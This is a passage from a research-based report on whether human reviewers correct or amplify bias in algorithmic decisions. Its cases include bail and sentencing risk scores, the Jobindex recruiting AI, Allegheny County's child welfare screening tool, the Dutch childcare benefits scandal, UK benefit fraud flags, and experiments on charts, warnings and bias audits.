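Judges have more reasons to depart from a score at sentencing. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk assessment for nonviolent felonies to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the recommendation probably caused the difference. But fewer than half of those recommended for diversion received it.

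The assessment did not change the overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders, and the researchers found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use it less over time.

Much of the judges' resistance to the risk scores concerned age. Young people have high scores because they reoffend more, but judges traditionally punish them less because they consider them less to blame. After the assessment was introduced, the chance of imprisonment for young defendants rose by four percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. These overrides made the court worse at locking up the people most likely to reoffend, but they were not necessarily mistakes, because the judges were also considering blame, which the score did not measure.

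Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the risk assessment widened racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to a low-risk result. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but judges were also more likely to be lenient with White defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study's published version (2024) found that race robustly predicted departures from the assessment's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

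Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found a similar problem with bail in Kentucky, where the advice was to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. Judges were more likely to override this advice for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. This pattern fits selective adherence, and it can produce a racial gap even if everyone at a given risk level gets the same advice.

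Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compares cases in which judges received explicit recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests this is because a judge who releases someone against advice may take all the blame if something goes wrong, while one who followed a recommendation can cite it in their defense.

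Virginia offers some support for this. The state also introduced a risk assessment for sex offenders that could only recommend longer sentences, yet their sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Many judges had told them in interviews that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. If that is right, a recommendation can change decisions without giving the judge new information about the defendant, and the defendants who benefit are those the judge was already inclined to release.

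### Should judges have less discretion?

Critics of judicial discretion argue that overrides bring back the human errors and prejudices that scores were meant to reduce. Besides the evidence from Angelova and colleagues, they can cite *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated bail decisions made by an algorithm. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, the algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could have done so while reducing racial disparities.

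The simulation found such large gains because the judges were inconsistent. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained additional people at every level of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges were also too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. Even a model that imitated the judges did better than they did, presumably because it left out their day-to-day inconsistency.

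These figures assume that judges follow the algorithm, which no court in the studies above did. The researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They used the random assignment of cases to judges of differing strictness, then tried several assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges detained. Ashesh Rambachan later studied the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions where they make such mistakes would help, but the effect of replacing all their decisions depends on what bail is meant to achieve.

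Stevenson and Doleac add that simulations like this can mistake a judge's values for errors. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have predicted the risk accurately and still thought jail was wrong. This objection is strongest at sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims. It is weaker in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because judges there could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. The results there were also similar for younger and older defendants.

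Defenders of discretion reply that strictly enforcing the scores would also enforce the bias in arrest records. The Dane County trial partly supports them, because strictly following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-White defendants. Skilled judges can also add information, as the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city did. But a judge who knows that arrest records are biased must still decide how much to discount a particular record, and the studies contain no evidence that most judges do this well.

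The Dane County and mid-Atlantic results seem to conflict, but the studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations, including the county's choice of how much risk to accept. Angelova and colleagues removed that choice by giving the algorithm the same release rate as each judge. An algorithm could rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still recommend more unnecessary detentions if the county set its cutoff too low. The county could then raise the cutoff without reducing its judges' power. The two places also had different tools and judges, so part of the disagreement may be real.

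Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge performs. A court that used them to decide which judges may override the algorithm and which must follow it would take discretion away from some good judges and leave it with some bad ones.

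They suggest telling judges to ignore race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting cash bail, and giving judges regular feedback about the people they released. They did not test whether such training works. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule about when to show judges the PSA. The best rule they found, which would show it only when the scores were high and there was a flag for violence, would have reduced errors by just one percentage point.

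Larger changes may need more than a new score. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched from another risk assessment to the PSA in 2014 and changed related policies at the same time. MDRC found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The PSA itself may have contributed little to this result, since the county had already been using a risk assessment and the policy changes could also explain it.

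### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance, and that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They point to the high override rates and to Virginia, where the influence of the scores faded. They also cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk assessments. The review rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools had unequal effects by race but reported a shortage of good studies.

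Their conclusion is fair as a description of judges on average, and it counts against the common fear that judges will rubber-stamp a score. It is less informative about bias, because a judge who ignores half of all recommendations can still follow the harsh ones more readily for Black defendants, and an average across all cases would not reveal it. The Virginia and Kentucky results suggest that this uneven use of recommendations is a more realistic danger in American courts than rubber-stamping.

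The findings may not carry over to newer kinds of AI. A PSA printout gives a judge three results and a recommendation but no argument, while a language model can write a fluent explanation of why a particular defendant should stay in jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It chose cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did, in every subgroup. The experiment used a single prompt and a model much weaker than today's, and no judge read the model's explanations, so it doesn't show how far judges would have followed them.

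## Records from recruiting, child welfare and benefits offices

A judge at a bail hearing has to decide about every defendant who appears. In some other offices, AI also affects which people a reviewer looks at. A recruiter may contact only the candidates on a model's list, and a benefits officer may check only the claims a model flags. These reviewers can reduce bias in the cases they see, but they may never see the people the model left out.

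### Recruiters on a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates to fill employers' vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has shown them 100 suggested candidates at the start of each search. They can choose from this list and then search for more, or skip it and do all the searching themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters consulted the list for 37,070 of these and skipped it for 21,695.

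The researchers measured gender bias with a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of available women selected / share of available men selected

A ratio of 1.0 means that women and men in the database had the same chance of selection. If recruiters contact 10 in every 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.7 means they contact 7 in every 1,000 women. To see what the AI would have done alone, the researchers took as many people from the top of each list as the recruiter contacted for that vacancy.

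| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who consulted the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found in later searches | 0.876 |

Men had the advantage in every row, and it was largest when the AI chose alone. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI learned older patterns from its training data, some of which may come from the period before 2021 when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos.

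Recruiters' choices became more balanced as they looked more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.687 for the candidates they saw in search results and 0.813 for the candidates they contacted. The ratios also varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think workload is a plausible reason, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, but they did not test this.

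The evidence that recruiters chose more evenly than the AI is fairly strong, but it is less clear that consulting the AI made them fairer. They decided when to consult it, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy looked, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. The AI's top suggestions indicate that they did, with a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. That difference of about 0.03 is most of the 0.041 by which recruiters who consulted the list did better. The paper's text puts this advantage at 0.063 and calls it statistically significant, but the ratios it lists differ by only 0.041.

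The ratio also compares selected candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, recruiters would contact more men even if they didn't prefer men. This can't explain the whole gap, because men were also more likely to be selected within 85% of the 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.59 among electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women. In hairdressing and personal care it was 3.19, so an overall ratio could be near 1.0 even if there were large gaps in both directions.

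Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names where necessary. This is probably a minor problem, since the method was about 99% accurate when it gave an answer and the trends were the same among people who had stated their gender. A more important limitation is that Jobindex hid names and photos from recruiters, so they could not easily favour or reject someone for being a woman. Participants in the hiring experiments saw names or gender. The Jobindex results may not apply to a company that shows recruiters names and photos.

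Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire, so the study covers only the first contact. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Still, candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to reply positively, which is evidence against the idea that recruiters were choosing less suitable candidates to balance the lists.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model based on county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of mental health services. State law requires an investigation for more serious allegations, so the tool does not affect those decisions.

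The first version of the tool predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, which was the highest result for any child in the report. A caseworker gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor made the final decision. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the county investigated unless a supervisor approved an override.

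Some of the early scores were wrong because a technical fault made the tool read zeros in place of facts about a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test the reviewers. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for investigation by default, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When staff sent a case in this range for investigation, investigators opened it for services more than half the time if the score had been too low, and 15% of the time otherwise. But staff showed little sign of resisting scores that were too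 high, except at the top of the scale.

The staff could make these corrections without noticing the fault. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct facts. They also had experience making the same decisions without a score, which people hired later would not have.

This is good evidence that reviewers can correct individual errors when they have a separate source of information, but weaker evidence that they can catch bias against a subgroup. If neighbours and teachers report Black families too readily, the excess reports will appear in the county's records and also affect the score, so a caseworker who checks one against the other will find they agree.

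### Did staff narrow the racial gap?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. It reported that staff had cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a new dataset. The next table gives the corrected figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

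| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held after the correction, but a finding about accuracy did not. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because an investigation can itself lead to the foster placement that the tool predicts.

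The size of the imaginary policy's gap depends on its cutoff. In the original analysis, a cutoff of 15 gave the second-largest gap of those the researchers tried. They chose it because the tool's "high risk" range starts there and because the policy would then investigate about as many children as the staff did. The second reason doesn't hold in the corrected data, where the policy would investigate about 59% of these Black and White children and the staff investigated about 47%. But the tool's gap is larger than the staff's at other cutoffs too. In the corrected counts, it would be 13.9 points if the county investigated everyone at medium risk or above and 11.7 points if it investigated only the default cases.

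In the first two rows of the table, the racial gap in the staff's decisions is almost the same before and after the tool arrived. The staff may have kept to their own judgement, which was less unequal than the tool's, rather than detecting and correcting a bias.

Interviews with 13 caseworkers and supervisors support both descriptions. Nine thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services and too low if they had little. One caseworker wanted to dismiss a report with the maximum score because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Since Black families in the county had more contact with public services on average, objections like these would reduce the racial gap even if nobody had race in mind. One supervisor said the reduction was "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they did consider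 race, because they believed people report Black families too readily.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may be in danger more often. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) makes a different criticism, that the county introduced the tool to improve decisions, but call screeners now ironically have to offset its bias as well as do their original job.

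### When the tool constrains the staff

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison with a hypothetical automatic policy "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without staff. They instead used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to examine whether the tool changed what staff did.

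Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points. Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%.

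A tool can reduce its users' racial gap even if its own gap is larger than theirs. Before 2016, staff were more likely to investigate a Black child than a White child with an equally high score. The default pushed them towards investigating both, which left less room for unequal treatment. The range of racial gaps among individual staff members also narrowed. In this account, the tool limits the reviewers' bias, and requiring a supervisor's approval helps by making overrides harder.

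The study has its own weaknesses. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, and both have interests in a data consulting company. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected the treatment of Black and White families differently after 2016. The overall gap widened again in later years, although the improvement at the highest scores lasted. Unjustified reports about Black families could also distort these scores, much as biased arrest records distort risk scores in court.

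Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, provide better evidence on cause and effect because they studied an agency that gave staff access to a risk score at random. They found that access reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. Staff had no default to follow, so a score can help without one. However, Black children made up only 4% of the agency's cases, compared with about half in Allegheny County.

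Other child welfare staff seem to give scores little weight. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it.

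Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated official page, describes the tool as still in use to support, not replace, professional judgement. In November 2018, after these studies began, the county stopped using public assistance records as a model input and added birth records, so the corrected gap of 17.9 points applies to a version that staff no longer see.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

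The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it from parents who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it scored new applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, using a model trained on past applications. Staff checked those with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

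Amnesty International's 2021 report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the staff who reviewed flagged applications received no information about why the model had scored them highly. They could not tell whether an application had been flagged because the claim was suspicious or because the parent was a foreign national.

An explanation might not have been enough, because the rules were so strict. A parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. A reviewer who thoroughly checked a file the model had flagged could therefore confirm the flag by finding a minor mistake.

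Accurate review can still produce a biased result. Suppose 30% of applications from citizens and foreign nationals alike contain a minor mistake, and the model flags foreign nationals three times as often.

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a minor mistake | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged and checked | 50 | 150 |
| Penalised after an accurate check | 15 | 45 |

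The reviewer applies the rule correctly in all 200 files, but foreign nationals are three times as likely as citizens to lose their benefit. As with the missed diagnoses, the flags look equally reliable in both groups, and the bias shows up only if someone checks the unflagged cases. Anyone who checked those cases among citizens would find 285 unpunished mistakes.

Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The model was only one cause, because teams at the tax authority also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to parents who used them. The scandal is strong evidence that manual review can fail, but it does not show how much of the harm came from the model.

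### Benefit advances in the United Kingdom

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An advance is a loan for people who can't wait for their first payment. In February 2024 the DWP analysed whether the model treated groups differently. Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and *The Guardian* reported on it that December.

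The analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The released version did not show which groups fared worse. The department had not tested for differences by race, sex, religion and some other characteristics. It still considered the model reasonable and proportionate to use. One safeguard it cited was that a person always makes the final decision about a payment. It told the newspaper that a caseworker looks at all the available information.

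A caseworker can clear an honest claimant whom the model flagged, but only after the claimant has waited for the check. In the Dutch example, 35 citizens and 105 foreign nationals had their files checked even though they had made no mistake. If each check delayed a payment, foreign nationals would face three times as many unnecessary delays as citizens, even with a perfect reviewer.

The department could support its argument with records showing how often caseworkers cleared honest claimants in each group and how long those claimants waited. Without such figures, the presence of a caseworker gives reason to hope that the differences shrink before the final decision, but does not show that they do.

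### A hypothesis about the differences

The results may depend on what reviewers knew, how much time they had, and whether they could look beyond the people the AI picked out.

| | What reviewers knew | Time | Beyond the AI's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish recruiters | CVs, without names or photos | Less per vacancy in busy periods | Could search the whole database |
| Allegheny staff | The caller's report and county records | Enough to consult the records, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues | Could investigate families with low scores |
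| Dutch benefits staff | The application, but not the reason for the flag | Unclear | Checked the applications they received |
| British caseworkers | The available information about the claim | Unclear | Decided on the claims they received |

The hypothesis is that reviewers are more likely to narrow a model's gap between groups if they have information the model lacks or misinterprets, enough time to use it, and the freedom to choose people the model passed over. The Danish recruiters and the Allegheny staff had at least some of each, and their choices were more balanced than the model's. The Dutch reviewers, whose review failed, had little to help them question a flag.

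Letting staff look beyond the AI's selections has different effects in recruiting and benefits offices. A woman whom the Danish AI leaves out can still get a message if a recruiter finds her by searching. Checking claims the AI didn't flag doesn't directly help a wrongly flagged benefit claimant, but it can reveal that unflagged groups make just as many mistakes.

Several facts count against a simple version of the hypothesis. In Allegheny County, the racial gap narrowed most where the default gave staff the least discretion. Most bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm, even though they had information it lacked. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, notes that overrides may reduce racial disparities in child welfare but can disadvantage Black defendants in court. Reviewers' beliefs about the people in the files, and the rules on what reviewers can do about a mistake, may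 matter as much as time or information.

The four cases are also a poor sample. Researchers chose the Danish and American offices because they had detailed records and were willing to share them, while the Dutch case became famous because it went badly. An office that lets researchers study its decisions may take more care over them. A better test would vary one condition at a time, for example by having Jobindex randomly choose which recruiters see the AI's list or how long they have for each vacancy.

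## Ways to make review catch bias

Organisations can try to help each reviewer notice bias, or they can check many reviews together. Researchers have run more experiments on the first approach, mostly with lay people, and some of the encouraging results are weaker than they look.

### A chart of the AI's bias

The most direct way to help reviewers is to show them, as they decide, how biased the system is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 Americans, half of them Black and half White. Participants granted or denied parole to people in profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and which facts contributed to the bias.

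Denying parole to someone who would not reoffend counted as a false positive. For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between the false positive rates for Black and White candidates, ignoring which was higher. The average gap was 39.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 19.8 with the AI and 17.0 with the AI and the chart. Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer than when people decided alone.

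But the gap would have shrunk anyway, because the later conditions had more decisions. Someone who decided alone saw only two Black and two White candidates who would not reoffend. Suppose that person tossed a coin for each candidate. The coin would deny parole to neither member of a pair with probability 1/4, to one with probability 1/2, and to both with probability 1/4. Comparing the two pairs gives three possible gaps:

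- no gap, with probability 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8;
- a gap of 50 points, with probability 1/2;
- a gap of 100 points, with probability 1/8.

The average gap is 1/2 × 50 + 1/8 × 100 = 37.5 points, even though a coin has no racial bias. With n candidates of each race, the average gap is (2n)! / (n! × n! × 4ⁿ). That is 27.3 points in the second condition, which has four candidates of each race, and 19.6 points in the third, which has eight.

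The next table compares the participants with the coin on three measures.

| Average gap between Black and White candidates, in points | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: participants | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| False positive rate: coin | 37.5 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| False negative rate: participants | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| False negative rate: coin | 37.5 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
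| Share denied parole: participants | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Share denied parole: coin | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The coin is only a rough benchmark, because the participants got about 60% of decisions right and someone who rarely denied parole would have smaller gaps. Still, the number of decisions could explain most of the improvement. The only figure far below the coin's is the 19.8 for false positives with AI advice, and those participants had no chart. The gaps between men and women also shrank, although the charts concerned only ethnicity. Daish and colleagues could not explain why people became fairer on so many measures, but we would expect this if the extra decisions were responsible.

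The researchers anticipated this problem and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the study. They report that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference. That is hard to reconcile with the coin's calculated gap, which falls by almost half between the first condition and the third.

The study also did not test whether people can catch a biased AI, because the AI was not biased. The researchers balanced its recommendations so that it was right half the time for every group. They generated the charts from random numbers, so a chart showing severe bias did not reflect the advice beside it.

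A better experiment would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition and pair an actually biased model with an accurate chart. It would also keep the direction of each person's gap, so that chance differences cancel out in the average. Daish and colleagues could partly check their result using their existing data, by drawing a balanced set of eight decisions from each of the longer conditions and comparing those.

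### Explanations, feedback and warnings

Other experiments have used AI that really did make systematic errors, though not about groups of people. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) had 1,263 people estimate the number of dots in 16 pictures. An algorithm gave them estimates by counting the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaling up. Most of the dots were in the middle, so its estimates were far too low.

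Some participants saw which areas the algorithm had counted, some learned the correct answer after each picture, and some got both kinds of help.

| Help given | Followed the advice | Accuracy, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Less | No better, possibly worse |
| Correct answers | Slightly less | Better |
| Both | Much less | No clear difference |

The 2022 paper reported that the explanation made people's estimates worse. In a later version in *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms*, Biermann (2024) concludes only that the explanation did not help, because much of the harm disappeared when the researchers left out implausibly low guesses. In both versions, people who saw the explanation moved away from the bad advice without getting closer to the truth. They could work out that the algorithm's number was too low, but not what the right number was. Similarly, Schoeffer's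 participants could see that an AI was using gender, but not which of its recommendations were wrong.

Feedback is more promising. A further 302 people had both kinds of help, and in half of their pictures the dots were evenly spread, which made the algorithm accurate. They followed its advice more closely on those pictures and did not give up on it after seeing it fail on the others. A reviewer might likewise learn that a model is reliable for most people but not for one subgroup.

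But the dot task made learning unusually easy. The correct answer appeared at once, and the algorithm's error was large and always in the same direction. Judges wait much longer to learn whether a decision was right, and they never find out for the defendants they detain. Feedback is probably most useful in jobs where every case gets an answer soon, such as reading scans that a laboratory test will check.

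Simple warnings modestly reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), Vicente and Matute repeated their earlier medical task, in which volunteers picked up an AI's systematic error and kept making it on their own. Volunteers classified 60 images of invented tissue with a biased AI's help, then 25 without it. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its mistakes and adopt its bias than those told that it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped.

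In the third experiment, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI throughout. The task was easy, as volunteers only had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common, and the AI mainly introduced mistakes. A warning makes more sense when the AI is useful overall. But such a warning is close to what Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and these results suggest that awareness of the risk reduces a biased system's influence without removing it.

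### Making reviewers think harder

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if the software made them think before accepting advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. For example, the software might withhold the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has made a decision, or make the reviewer wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), co-written by Krzysztof Gajos of Harvard, reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations. On average, the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

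Reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about mental health emergencies, the setting Adam and colleagues had used. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's advice introduced. One possible reason is that thinking harder about a case doesn't supply the missing information, such as how the model would have responded to a call about a Black man if he were White.

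Li and Fan, in *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested rewarding people for finding and correcting biased predictions. In the first of two experiments, this reduced bias without making predictions less accurate. In the second, the reward worked better than a reward for accuracy mainly among people who enjoy demanding mental work. An employer using this approach would need to identify which corrections deserve a reward. If it can measure the model's bias well enough to do that, fixing the model may be simpler.

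The same help can also affect different reviewers in different ways. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?* (Lee, 2025), US police officers predicted whether young offenders would be rearrested within three years, before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Only Black officers significantly lowered their predictions after seeing it, a difference that an average across all the officers would have hidden.

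Adding a second reviewer is another option. Daish and colleagues cite evidence that group decisions can reduce the influence of social bias, including a 2023 experiment by Chiang and colleagues on predicting reoffending. They also warn that the wish to agree can make groups less accurate. If both reviewers see the same misleading file, the second may simply confirm the first.

Many proposed remedies have had no such trial. *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, a review of research on medical AI, found that researchers mostly recommended ways to reduce bias, including stronger human oversight, without testing them.

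### Monitoring many decisions

Pooling cases gives reviewers more decisions to compare, which better screens and training can't do. The illustrative judge who needed about four years to detect a gap between false positive rates of 30% and 20% could detect it in about two and a half months by combining records with 19 similar colleagues. For a group that makes up 2% of the caseload, the time needed would fall from 42 years to about two.

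Gaube and colleagues' framework divides oversight into layers. One is real-time oversight, the review of individual cases. Another is the systemic layer, in which developers look at results from many cases and retrain or redesign the model, or change how staff work with it. A compliance officer can also order changes when the system breaks a rule. Gaube and colleagues place monitoring for fairness between groups mainly in the systemic layer, because it needs data from days or weeks of decisions.

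An organisation can see where a gap between subgroups arises only if it records the model's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and, where possible, the outcome for each subgroup. Override rates alone can mislead. If a model flags one group twice as often as another and reviewers reject 20% of flags in each, the override rates are equal, but the final decisions keep the two-to-one ratio. The organisation also needs to check some people the model did not flag, or it will miss the kind of bias that affected Dutch benefit claimants.

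Someone must then have the authority to act on the figures. Under the framework, organisations should assign each oversight task to particular people. In its hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, producing charts or counting overrides isn't enough to show that a hospital's oversight works. The framework is a proposal drawn from several disciplines, and there is not yet evidence that hospitals using it treat groups more fairly.

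### Test cases that differ in one detail

Monitoring relies on real decisions, so some people may suffer before anyone sees a pattern. To check for bias before a system goes live, testers can submit the same case twice, changing only the person's race or sex.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) applies this method to a tool for courts. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, and the tool helps staff check the creditor's paperwork. The researchers compared the tool's accuracy on 155 cases as they varied the debtor's sex and race. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to disregard. This is better than failing to find a significant difference, which can happen because a study is too small. They set the limit at two percentage points, and all the differences passed.

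When the tool was wrong, people using it tended to do slightly worse than people who reviewed the same cases without it, so fair software did not guarantee that reviewers would correct its mistakes.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that changes an applicant's protected characteristic, runs the model again, and sends the file to a human reviewer if the decision flips. Suppose a model rejects 500 women and 500 men, but would have accepted 20 of the women had they been men. A recruiter with time to review 100 files would find about two of those women by choosing files at random, and about four by choosing at random from the women's files. If the method correctly identified all 20, the recruiter could review every one.

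Tests with altered cases can miss bias that works through proxies. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs never used race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the result, and the test would have found no bias. Testers could also change other facts, such as whether a loan applicant attended a women's college, but they would first have to suspect that those facts mattered. They can use the same method on reviewers by giving different people the same file under different names. That would reveal prejudice in the reviewers even if the model treated both versions equally.

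### Testing the reviewers

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- Causal power means being able to change what happens. Ofqual's advisory group did not have it.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system, the situation and the effects of stepping in. Dutch benefits staff did not know why the model had flagged a claim.
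- Self-control means being able to act deliberately and stay attentive, which is difficult at the end of a long shift.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Some of the bankers in the JRC interviews would have accepted discriminatory advice if it suited their employer.

The list helps explain why a review fails. A bias chart might improve a banker's epistemic access, but it would not help if the bank wanted the biased result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to do much about people with conflicting interests.

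An organisation still has to check whether reviewers who seem to meet the conditions actually correct bias. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed that the AI Act require such tests for every high-risk use. The simplest test would compare the results of human review with the results of following the AI's recommendations unchanged.

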